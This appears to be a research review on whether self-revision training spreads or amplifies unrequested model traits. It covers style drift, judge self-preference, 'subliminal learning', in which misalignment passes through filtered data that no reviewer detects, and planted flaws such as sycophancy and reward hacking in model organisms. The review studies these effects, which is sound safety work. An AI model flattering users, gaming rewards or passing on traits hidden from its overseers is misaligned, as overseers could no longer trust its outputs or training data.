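Most of the direct evidence on unrequested changes comes from models rewriting human text. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and measured 13 features of style before and after. When told to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. On average, commas rose by 67% and emotion words by 14%, while contractions fell by 31%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

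Asking the models simply to rewrite the story changed it about as much, and in the same directions, as asking them to improve it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice shrank the average effect by only 32%. That instruction worked fairly well on some things the models tend to add, such as emotion words, but poorly on things they tend to remove, such as "I" and "my".

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models made large changes to essays even under narrow instructions. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with expert feedback and the students' own second drafts. When students revised, they changed the share of each part of speech by less than about 5%. Models told to make only minimal edits used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. Some edits meant to fix grammar also changed what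 the essay argued. For example, a model deleted "perhaps" from a student's statement that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars".

The models in that study also increased their use of both positive and negative language, the latter by 24–38%. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, found that the tone of English texts became more negative while that of a set of German texts became much more positive. So revision does not consistently make text more positive, and its effect on tone has to be measured for each model, language and kind of text.

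Specific feedback seems to limit unrequested changes. Abdulhai and colleagues saw larger emotional shifts when the models revised without the experts' comments. A model may similarly make fewer habitual changes when a critique names a precise fault than when the request is simply to improve the answer.

These results are hard to apply mainly because people wrote the original texts. A model's own draft already has the model's commas, adjectives and tone, so a rewrite may have little left to add. In van Nuenen's data, contractions fell sharply in transcribed speech but hardly at all in written recollections, which were already more formal. The rewriting seems to move text toward a preferred level of formality. Amplification requires that level to be higher than the one in the model's direct answers, and we can't tell from rewrites of human text whether it is.

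### Critiques follow standards the model already has

Critiques may not reliably keep revisions to what the written principle asks for. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compared revisions written after a critique with revisions requested directly, scoring both with a preference model trained on human judgments of harmlessness. Critiques improved the scores of small models but made almost no difference to the scores of large ones. For the large models, the revision request and what they had already learned about harmless answers were apparently enough. The scores covered only harmlessness, so critiques may still have affected tone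 or length. For instance, an overstated critique might prompt a more anxious or apologetic rewrite than the principle requires.

The measurements did show one change that no principle asked for. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while helpfulness scores from a separate preference model fell. But the prompts were attempts to obtain harmful help, and refusing to provide it is bound to look less helpful, so the drop is better seen as a side effect of the stated goal than as an unrelated habit.

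Bell and colleagues compared their method with Self-Refine, an earlier technique in which a model repeatedly gives itself feedback and rewrites its answer. With Self-Refine's original prompts, the feedback sometimes followed values the model probably already had, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of the principles it was supposed to apply. This lowered the answers' scores on those principles.

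It's a passing remark in an appendix, with no count of how often this happened, and Self-Refine's original prompts were not designed around a constitution. After the researchers rewrote the prompts to refer to each principle, a single cycle cut violations from 7.7% to 1.8%. Careful prompting can evidently keep a critic focused on the listed principles most of the time, but this result doesn't show what happens to qualities that aren't on the list.

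In another test, they replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a short constitution and ran 500 red-team prompts through the critique and revision loop. The answers took on a more combative tone, but the model still did not comply with the truly harmful requests, and the average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. The model's existing values prevailed over an opposing principle, so they would presumably have at least as much influence on matters the principles don't cover.

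### Do models favour their own writing?

A critic with a bias toward its own writing could leave the model's habits alone or even reward them. The best-known study of this in a revision loop is Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*. They define self-bias as the average gap between the score a model gives its own output and the output's true quality:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\big),$$

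where $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for output $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the true quality, estimated by a human rater or an automatic measure. A second statistic, distance skewness, captures how lopsided the errors are.

The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, all long since superseded. The tasks were translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, writing a text that contains about 30 given concepts, and solving maths problems. Each model criticised and rewrote its output for up to ten steps, keeping a rewrite only if it gave the rewrite a higher score.

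In the translation task, scores ranged from 0 for a perfect translation to −25, with 5 points off for each major error. A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from the start and the end of the process. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve.

In one example from the paper, GPT-4 translates a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. Its first draft described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and two refinements later it still had the wrong animals and the wrong meaning. The refinements did change "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human's score stayed at −11.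 More generally, the outputs of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini became more fluent and easier to understand over the ten steps, according to an automatic measure.

Part of the rising bias probably comes from the rule for keeping rewrites. Even a judge that is right on average makes random errors, and the rule keeps rewrites the judge happens to overrate and discards those it underrates. Consistent with this, when LLaMA2-7B picked the best of its own translations, its self-bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. These experiments never changed the model's weights, so the growing error in its judgement of its own work isn't amplification of a disposition, though training on the chosen outputs could turn it into one.

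More recent work found that not all models favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and other models' answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equal in quality. They counted a choice only if the model made it in both orders of presentation, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't involve the model's own answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

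*UDA* (2025), a paper on reducing judges' biases, reports a similar spread. Some models rated their own answers as much as 38% lower than other judges did, and others rated them up to 90% higher. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them. It also found a preference for related models in 9 of 12 pairings among models built on Qwen. This preference could matter in shared-base training if one checkpoint ranks another's answers.

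Yang and colleagues intend their baseline to remove general style preferences, but it seems unable to do so fully. It counts every pair of outside answers from both sides, so a preference for long answers, for example, cancels out of the baseline, but it still has an effect when a model that writes long answers judges its own. The difference between favouring a style and recognising one's own writing may not matter much for amplification, because a judge that favours the model's style will reinforce that style whether or not it recognises the author.

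A bigger gap between these studies and self-training is that when a model ranks two of its own answers, a general preference for its own output doesn't favor either one. The question is whether it prefers the more typical answer, with more of its usual phrases and opinions. In the nearest test, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations. All three then overrated the translations more than before (or underrated them less), mainly because the paraphrases were worse and the models scored them as improvements. This is suggestive, but it compares a model's style with another system's, not two answers from the same model.

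### How a principle can pull other traits along

Even a judge with no bias toward its own writing can favour compliments if they tend to accompany something it rewards. Young (2026) gives a precise theory of this in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's preferences between answers replace human ones. Young asks how a model can improve by learning from its own judgments without any new information.

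The proposed answer is that pretraining already encodes human values in a model's internal representations, but ordinary generation makes little use of them. Young writes $h(x,y)$ for the list of numbers that represents answer $y$ to prompt $x$ inside the model. The theory makes three linear assumptions:

- True safety is $\langle h, v^*\rangle$ plus noise, so safety corresponds to a direction $v^*$ among the representations.
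- The log-probability of an answer is $\langle h, w\rangle$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The direction $w$ reflects everything the model learned in pretraining, most of which has nothing to do with values.
- A constitution $c$ makes the model judge answers by their score $\langle h, v_c\rangle$. It works like a projection, picking out one direction and ignoring the rest.

If developers then apply DPO to the model's judgments, the best solution replaces $w$ with $w + \lambda v_c$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$ is larger when training holds the model less tightly to its starting point. For small $\lambda$, the model becomes safer exactly when $v_c$ and $v^*$ are positively related, given how the model's answers vary.

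Young's interest is in safety, but a lemma in the appendix covers any property $\phi$ that the representation captures:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[\phi] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[\phi] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi, \langle h, v_c\rangle\big) + O(\lambda^2).$$

Let $\phi$ be 1 if an answer contains a compliment and 0 otherwise. If 10% of answers contain one, and those answers score on average one unit higher than the rest on the constitution's direction, the covariance between $\phi$ and the score is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.09$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the compliment rate rises from 10% to about 11.8%. If answers with compliments scored lower than the rest, the rate would fall.

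Young's own toy example has the same side effect. Safety is the first of two coordinates, the generation direction is $(0.1, 0.995)$, and the constitution's direction is $(0.95, 0.31)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new generation direction is $(1.05, 1.305)$. The safety component grows from 0.1 to 1.05, as intended, but the other component also grows, by 31%, because the constitution's direction isn't exactly along the safety axis.

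The theory shows that correlated traits should move, but not how far they move in a real model. It includes no experiments and can't predict from a constitution's wording which direction the constitution will select. Young warns that principles favouring "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might select directions that make a model less safe. With repeated training, Young expects the model to move steadily toward a fixed direction if the constitution always selects the same one, and to drift less predictably if it doesn't.

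The theory also concerns preference judgments, so it applies to the reinforcement stage and to DPO on ranked answers. A covariance among ordinary answers doesn't determine what a rewrite will contain. It seems plausible that a model asked for a more harmless answer would also add more of whatever it associates with harmlessness, but this is a guess that doesn't follow from the theory.

### When a critic catches its own faults

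One objection is that self-criticism often works. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, the same model wrote the draft, the critique and the revision, and violations of the principles fell in every combination of model and dataset. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest drop, from 47.3% to 13.3% on one set of prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1. Models are often better at spotting a fault in a finished answer than at avoiding it, and if that is true of flattery, critique could reduce it.

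In these successes, each fault had a written principle, and the model scored itself on each principle separately. An unstated disposition has no such principle, so it wouldn't get a separate score. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with ethical concerns that the constitution states poorly. Judging qualities separately also seems to reduce self-preference, which Yang and colleagues cut by 31.5% on average by having judges compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity one at a time.

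The critic must also be able to recognise the fault. GPT-4 could not find its mistranslation of the Yoruba sentence by itself. It reached "4-month-old mice" in two refinements when Xu and colleagues gave it feedback from a system that could see a correct translation and marked only the location, type and severity of each error. Model size also helped somewhat, since self-bias levelled off after the fifth step in the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing in the smaller ones. A compliment is much easier to spot than a mistranslation, so many tics are more likely to survive because the critic doesn't treat them as faults than because it can't recognise them.

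Criticism is also less useful when there is little to fix. On a constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4.1-Mini's initial answers violated the principles only 0.27% of the time, and one cycle of the adapted Self-Refine raised this to 0.60%. With 500 prompts and three principles, that would be a rise from 4 violations to 9, which could be due to chance. But the paper notes that models tend to report violations where the outside judge finds none, and each unnecessary rewrite is another opportunity to add something the principles did not ask for.

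Revision can still remove a disposition the principles never mention if the model's own standards as a critic oppose it. For example, a model may habitually flatter users but criticize flattery when it reviews an answer, in which case revision would weaken the habit. Revision could equally strengthen a trait the model approves of as a critic, such as warmth or thoroughness. How the model judges a trait therefore predicts the effect of revision better than how often the model shows it.

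Training may weaken that judgement. When Bell and colleagues ran the critique loop again with models fine-tuned on revisions, the final answers could be worse than those from an ordinary model. They suggest this may be because the fine-tuned models had learned to mention the principles by name and copy the structure of good answers, so poor answers passed the self-evaluation and were never critiqued.

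## Can revised text pass on a disposition that no reader can find in it?

Comparing drafts with revisions can reveal a disposition only if it shows in the words. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training text, even though the text's content has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. If the effect also occurs with revisions, a developer could read and approve every revised answer and still train an unwanted trait into the next model.

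### Owls in lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, researchers tell GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loves owls. They do this in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts. The model then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers throw away every answer that isn't a plain list in the required format. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it about its favourite animal.

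The learner named the writer's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to the 2026 Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*. A control learner, trained on numbers from a writer with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control had the same training on the same kind of text, so learning from numbers alone can't explain the preference.

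Misalignment passed from writer to learner in the same way. The writer was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. In another version, the writer solved maths problems and wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with reasoning that looked harmless. Learners trained on this material still became misaligned, while learners trained on the reasoning of well-behaved writers did not.

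The filters might have missed traces of the traits, so Cloud and colleagues checked the data by running language-model classifiers, showing models the data as examples in a prompt, and reading many samples themselves. None of these methods reliably found any traces. Tests with different learners give better evidence, because if the lists contained a faint but ordinary reference to owls, any competent model should be able to learn from it. Yet lists from GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and most other pairings of different models showed no effect either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

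### Why the subject of the text doesn't matter

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem for a writer and a learner that start from the same weights. If training has since moved the writer slightly, a single, sufficiently small step of training the learner to imitate the writer's outputs can't move the learner away from the writer, whatever the prompts are about. It will usually move the learner closer.

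The reason follows from the zero-gradient result for unfiltered self-training. Let the learner have weights $\theta$ and the writer $\theta + \varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the direction in which the writer has moved and $\varepsilon$ is small. Write $g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the push from one answer. Averaged over the writer's answers, the push on the learner is approximately

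$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta+\varepsilon d}}[g] \approx \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[g]}_{=\,0} + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[g g^{\top}\big]\,d.$$

To see how much of this push points toward the writer, we take its inner product with $d$:

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(g \cdot d)^2\big] \ge 0.$$

An average of squares can't be negative, and it is zero only if moving the weights along $d$ has no first-order effect on the answers to these prompts. This is true whether $x$ asks about owls, numbers or the weather.

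The theorem doesn't determine how much of a trait will pass. The more ways a learner has to fit the text without the trait, the less of the trait it needs to absorb. Take a made-up model in which one weight, $a$, affects both the answer "owl" and the number 087, while another, $b$, affects only the number. The log-odds of writing 087 are $a + 3b$ plus a constant. The writer's $a$ is 0.1 higher than the learner's, so the writer produces 087 slightly more often. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the number, so the learner raises $a$ by 0.01 and $b$ by 0.03. It now writes 087 exactly as often as the writer does ($0.01 + 3 \times 0.03 = 0.1$), but it has acquired only a tenth of the writer's shift toward owls.

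The experiments differ from the theorem's setting in two ways. The theorem covers one tiny training step, whereas fine-tuning takes thousands of larger ones. It also concerns a writer whose weights differ from the learner's, but in the owl experiment the two were the same model, and only the writer had a system prompt. The misalignment experiments fit the theorem better because further training had changed the writer's weights.

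### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists are very different from revised answers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) came closest to testing revision in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, where they had a model rewrite ordinary English sentences while keeping their meaning fixed.

They used GPT-4.1 nano as both writer and learner. In a system prompt, they told the writer that it loved a particular animal, thought about it all the time and should fill its answers with that love. They then gave it sentences that Claude had written, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. They told it to paraphrase these faithfully, as "a lens, not a filter", and to output nothing else.

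A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower. For sentences unrelated to animals, they also removed paraphrases containing any word from a long list of associations, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "dive". Another model checked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%, mostly for clumsy wording.

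The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each, for ten passes, and asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times per question. They compared these copies with a neutral copy, trained on paraphrases that the same model had written without a system prompt. Copies trained on the dolphin-loving writer's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the neutral copy did. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point gain for owls was not statistically significant.

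Gisler and colleagues next had the writer paraphrase sentences that insulted its favourite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Learners trained on the paraphrased insults still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points, and eagles, by 12.8. The writer occasionally softened an insult. For example, it changed dolphins competing violently for mates to dolphins "passionately vying" for them. A check of the accepted dolphin paraphrases found seven such cases, or 0.3%, too few to explain much of the preference.

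The eagle-loving writer's paraphrases differed in style from the neutral writer's. They used "decide" 29 times and "countless" 24 times, while the neutral paraphrases used each word once. Each original sentence contributed about ten paraphrases, so a handful of sentences could produce these gaps. A word count reveals the differences, but they wouldn't make a reader think of eagles.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the result on another model in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to love tigers and had it paraphrase a general set of instructions and answers. The model trained on those paraphrases picked up the preference.

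A revision could therefore plausibly carry a trait that neither a person nor a model would notice in it. The effect could be stronger in critique-revision training than in the paraphrase experiment, because revising gives the writer much more freedom than strict paraphrasing and so lets in more of the writer's character, visibly or not. It could also be weaker, because the experiment's system prompt told the writer to put its love into everything, and a model gets no such instruction to express an ordinary verbal habit.

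The learner also sees less of the writer's prompt in critique-revision training, where it gets only the user's question. In the paraphrase experiment, it trained on the same instruction and sentence as the writer, without the system prompt. Gisler and colleagues note earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues in which just rewording the learner's prompt weakened transmission. Removing most of the writer's context might weaken it more, but nobody seems to have measured this.

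### What carries the signal?

Zur and colleagues (2025) made the first detailed proposal, token entanglement, in *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*. A language model picks its next token by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. There are far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so some unrelated tokens have overlapping vectors. Raising the probability of "owl" may then also raise that of "087". On this account, a model with a preference for owls produces "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a model trained on that output becomes slightly more likely to say "owl".

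*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2026) found that the effect persists even when the training data contains no entangled tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", the few positions where writers with different favourites would have chosen different next tokens. When they excluded those positions from the training loss, the trained model no longer picked up the preference.

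Entanglement may still contribute, since *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that it plays a causal but not dominant part in the number-list setting. Part of the disagreement may also come from loose terms. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four possible meanings of a "link" between an animal and a number: that the two rise together in the model's outputs, that their stored vectors point in similar directions, that the animal can be read from a hidden state, or that this state controls the answer. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

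A more general account drops the idea of special tokens. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an approximation that holds fairly well in real models. The log-probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is roughly an inner product of two vectors,

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle,$$

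one for the training example and one for the system prompt. Adding the system prompt "you love owls" therefore corresponds to a direction, $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. Nearly every example has some slight positive or negative correlation with that direction, whatever the example is about. Answers that a model wrote under the owl prompt lean positive on average, because the prompt made them likelier.

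Such slight leanings matter because they add up while random differences largely cancel. Suppose each example raises a learner's log-odds of saying "owl" by 0.0003 and also shifts them randomly by about 0.01 in either direction. After 100 examples, the consistent part comes to 0.03 and the random part to about 0.1, so the random part hides the trait. After 10,000 examples, the consistent part comes to 3 and the random part to about 1, so the trait stands out. A person who reads examples one at a time, or even a hundred at a time, has little chance of noticing the leaning.

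The account predicts that selecting existing text can pass on a disposition, without a writer who has it, and Aden-Ali and colleagues confirmed this. They took an ordinary set of preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer, and scored each pair by how much a system prompt increased a model's preference for the chosen answer. When the system prompt was to respond in Spanish, the top-scoring pairs contained no Spanish, but a model fine-tuned on them answered in Spanish. The method also worked across model families. In the reinforcement stage of constitutional training, the feedback model's choices might similarly pass on other dispositions that a principle's wording brings out in it. The effect would probably be much weaker, however, because ordinary preference labelling uses all the pairs, while Aden-Ali and colleagues kept only the most strongly affected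 ones.

Blank and colleagues studied the model's internal activations. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to these activations to shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt like "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding a steering vector, and that a learner trained on number lists written by the prompted model comes to add a similar vector by itself. When they removed the vector from the writer's activations but kept the prompt, the lists lost nearly all of their effect on the learner. When they used the vector without the prompt, the lists still affected the learner.

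This explains why some traits pass and others don't. Of 16 animals, learners generally picked up a preference for the ones whose vectors could change the model's stated favourite. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had any effect. Learners also acquired styles. One, trained only on numbers from a writer playing a pirate, described its typical day as "Arrr, plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing. Ahoy!" Another answered open-ended questions in haiku. The hidden route can therefore carry manners of speaking, which are closer than one-word preferences to the verbal habits at issue in critique-revision training.

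Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute the steering-vector account for prompted writers. In their experiments with Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, learners imitated a steering vector only when the writer had been using one, and they failed to fit a steering vector to a prompted writer's lists. But they took their vectors from requests like "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues took theirs from the system prompt the writer had received. A learner could imitate the second kind of vector without imitating the first. That would explain why the two papers' vector comparisons disagree, but not why the attempt to fit a vector failed.

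Hadley and Gultepe propose that the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and had the noisy copy both write the text and train on it. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, the noise should have overwhelmed it. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Accidental connections would differ from one pretrained model to another, which fits the failures to transfer between unrelated models.

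Dispositions can sometimes pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) reports that normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about Catholicism, the UK, Stalin and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. Gisler and colleagues point out that the text still contained associations with the target after filtering, so a careful reader might have found them. Free-form answers probably carry both a faint signal in their meaning, which any model can learn, and a signal in incidental details of wording, which only related models can learn. Revised answers are also free-form, so having an unrelated model write them reduces hidden transfer but may not eliminate it.

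### The dispute over LoRA

Most of the experiments on open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The rank of the addition sets how many independent changes it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole phenomenon depends on using LoRA. In their experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and faded at high ones. It vanished under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

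The made-up model with two weights illustrates a possible reason. A learner with many free weights can copy the numbers without changing the weights that determine which animals it prefers, but a learner with few may have to change those weights too.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on context. They trained a Qwen model on lists from a wolf-loving writer, under a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. Tested under the same prompt, the trained model chose wolves 97.9% of the time, against a baseline of 8.9%. Tested under Qwen's default prompt, it chose them 0.9% of the time. With no system prompt, the learned preference became tied to the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat. Those tokens are present in nearly every conversation with an assistant, so this dependence on context offers less protection than it might seem to.

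"Artifact" is probably too strong a word, because failures in this field often depend on the settings. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, for example, while Hadley and Gultepe brought the 8-billion-parameter version to nearly 100% preference for some animals. Qwen2.5-7B likewise acquires the trait under full fine-tuning when the learning rate is well tuned and the training data contains hundreds of thousands of number lists instead of the usual 10,000.

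Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found further evidence that when a learner fails to pick up a preference, the cause is its training rather than the text. Their program searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset, and it recovered prompts naming the writer's favourite animal even from lists that had failed to change a learner. When they changed the training, for instance by adjusting only the table that converts tokens into vectors, some models that had shown no effect began to show one.

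For critique-revision training, the amount of data may matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The 2022 recipe produced about 731,000 revised answers, far more than the 10,000 examples in most of the null results. Nobody can estimate from the number-list experiments how many revisions it would take to pass on a trait, because prose gives a model much else to learn. It's also unclear whether the paraphrase study used LoRA or full fine-tuning, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

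### When the writer and the learner start out the same

In all these experiments, a trait passed only when the model that wrote the data differed in some way from the model trained on it, such as by a system prompt, extra training or a steering vector. Where researchers selected existing data instead, the system prompt used for the selection supplied the difference. Whether critique-revision training creates such a difference depends on how it is set up.

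In the original recipe, the writer had been through RLHF and the learner had not. Cloud and colleagues' misalignment experiments had the same structure. Imitating the revisions could therefore pull the learner toward the writer on matters that neither the principles nor the revisions mention. For example, deleting every compliment from the data might not fully keep the learner from picking up the writer's tendency to give them. But this pull weakens as the learner becomes more like the writer, so it can transfer the writer's dispositions but not amplify them.

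In same-checkpoint training, $d$ is zero from the start. If the model also answers under the same prompt it will later train on, the theorem predicts no movement, as in unfiltered self-training.

The neutral learners in the paraphrase study come close to testing this. GPT-4.1 nano already chose dolphins 31.8% of the time. After it paraphrased the insulting sentences with no system prompt and trained on its own paraphrases, it chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Its rate for eagles went from 14.0% to 13.5%. So the model's mild existing preference stayed about the same after it trained on its own rewrites. However, the sentences disparaged these animals, which might have hidden a small upward drift. The test also involved no critique or attempt to improve the text.

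Even when the weights are identical, the revision prompt still sets the writer apart from the learner. Training a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one is called context distillation, and Hu and colleagues show that subliminal learning from a prompted writer is a special case of it. If $s^*$ is the prompt that produced the data, then the average loss of the unchanged model under any other prompt $s$ is

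$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big),$$

where the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. The loss is lowest at $s = s^*$, and under mild conditions no other prompt does as well. In principle, then, a large enough set of number lists contains enough information to identify the sentence "You love cats".

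By the same reasoning, a large enough set of revisions contains information about the instructions behind them. The drafts and critiques differ across examples, so the learner would mostly absorb what the examples have in common. If a request to remove harmful, unethical or toxic content puts a model into something like a stern or anxious frame of mind, the learner could become sterner in all its answers, even if no single revision reads as stern. This is an inference from experiments with much cruder prompts. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that it holds only if the request affects the model roughly as a single steering vector would. The prompt "You are a pirate" met that condition, but nobody has tested whether a revision request does.

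Such an increase would count as amplification, as it did when revisions visibly added compliments. But the revision request would have strengthened the disposition, and the hidden signal would only have transmitted that change.

In their lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) describe subliminal effects as "eliciting or amplifying" tendencies already latent in a model. They mean that the learner must already be capable of loving owls or speaking Spanish before faint correlations in the data can bring out that behavior. They don't say that the learner will show a tendency more strongly than the model that wrote its data, though "amplifying" may suggest it.

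Training on pairs of drafts and revisions might strengthen a hidden trait further. If developers use DPO to favour revisions over drafts, the training signal is the difference between the two, $\psi(p, r^+) - \psi(p, r^-)$ in the notation of Aden-Ali and colleagues. Whatever the revision request evokes in the writer would appear in that difference, and DPO would reward the learner for widening it. In theory, a trait that no reader could find in the revisions could then become stronger in the learner than it was in the writer, whether or not the writer had been asked to revise.

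## Does one round of self-revision strengthen misbehaviour planted in a model?

In the closest direct test so far, one planted flaw became more common after one round of self-revision, two became less common and a fourth stayed about the same. The test was part of Africa and Mani's study of consistency training, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Consistency training covers any method that trains a model to agree with itself across different samples, wordings or drafts. They count Constitutional AI's critique and revision as an example, but their own version had no written principles.

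### Planting a flaw and training on the result

Africa and Mani worked with model organisms, which are models that researchers give a known flaw to study it. They first fine-tuned an open model on examples of bad behaviour. The flawed model then answered new prompts (500 in the paper's worked example) using one of the consistency methods. Finally, they fine-tuned the flawed model on those answers and measured the flaw again. This is same-checkpoint training, so any real rise in the flaw is amplification.

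They planted four flaws:

- Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer. The model trained on about 20 problems about greatest common divisors, in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it. It then confirmed wrong answers too.
- Reward hacking, or scoring well on a task without really doing it, for instance by writing code that only handles the known test cases.
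- Emergent misalignment, which they produced with risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation. The model learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned "ambiance".

Five of the models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and each received every flaw five times, with a different random seed each time. Two 70-billion-parameter models each received every flaw once, for a total of 108 organisms. Africa and Mani report 602 training runs, but their tables add up to 682, apparently because the 602 excludes half the runs of two methods.

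Those two methods train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. One compares output probabilities and the other compares internal activations. The other five methods produce new training text. In self-confidence, the model writes three answers and keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability per token. Diverse decoding also produces three answers, using different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one when told to reason step by step or to reply in a structured format. In self-rewarding, the model scores its answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the score attached.

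The fifth, self-refinement, is the closest to critique-revision training. The flawed model drafted an answer and then saw the draft with the instruction "Please carefully review the draft answer above and provide an improved, final version." Africa and Mani fine-tuned it on the refined answer alone. The model wrote no separate critique and had only its own idea of an improvement to go by. All four flaws were therefore unstated in a sense, although at least some of them already violate a model's own standards, which most verbal tics don't.

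They had also intended to plant a preference for owls, which would have been much closer to a harmless unstated disposition. They dropped it because the preference took hold in fewer than 5 of 25 attempts.

### What refinement did to each flaw

The table gives results for models of up to 20 billion parameters. Changes are in percentage points. Greedy self-training, the control in the last column, trains the flawed model on its most likely answers without refining or selecting them.

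| Planted flaw | Average rate before | Change after self-refinement | Runs in which the flaw fell | Change after greedy self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
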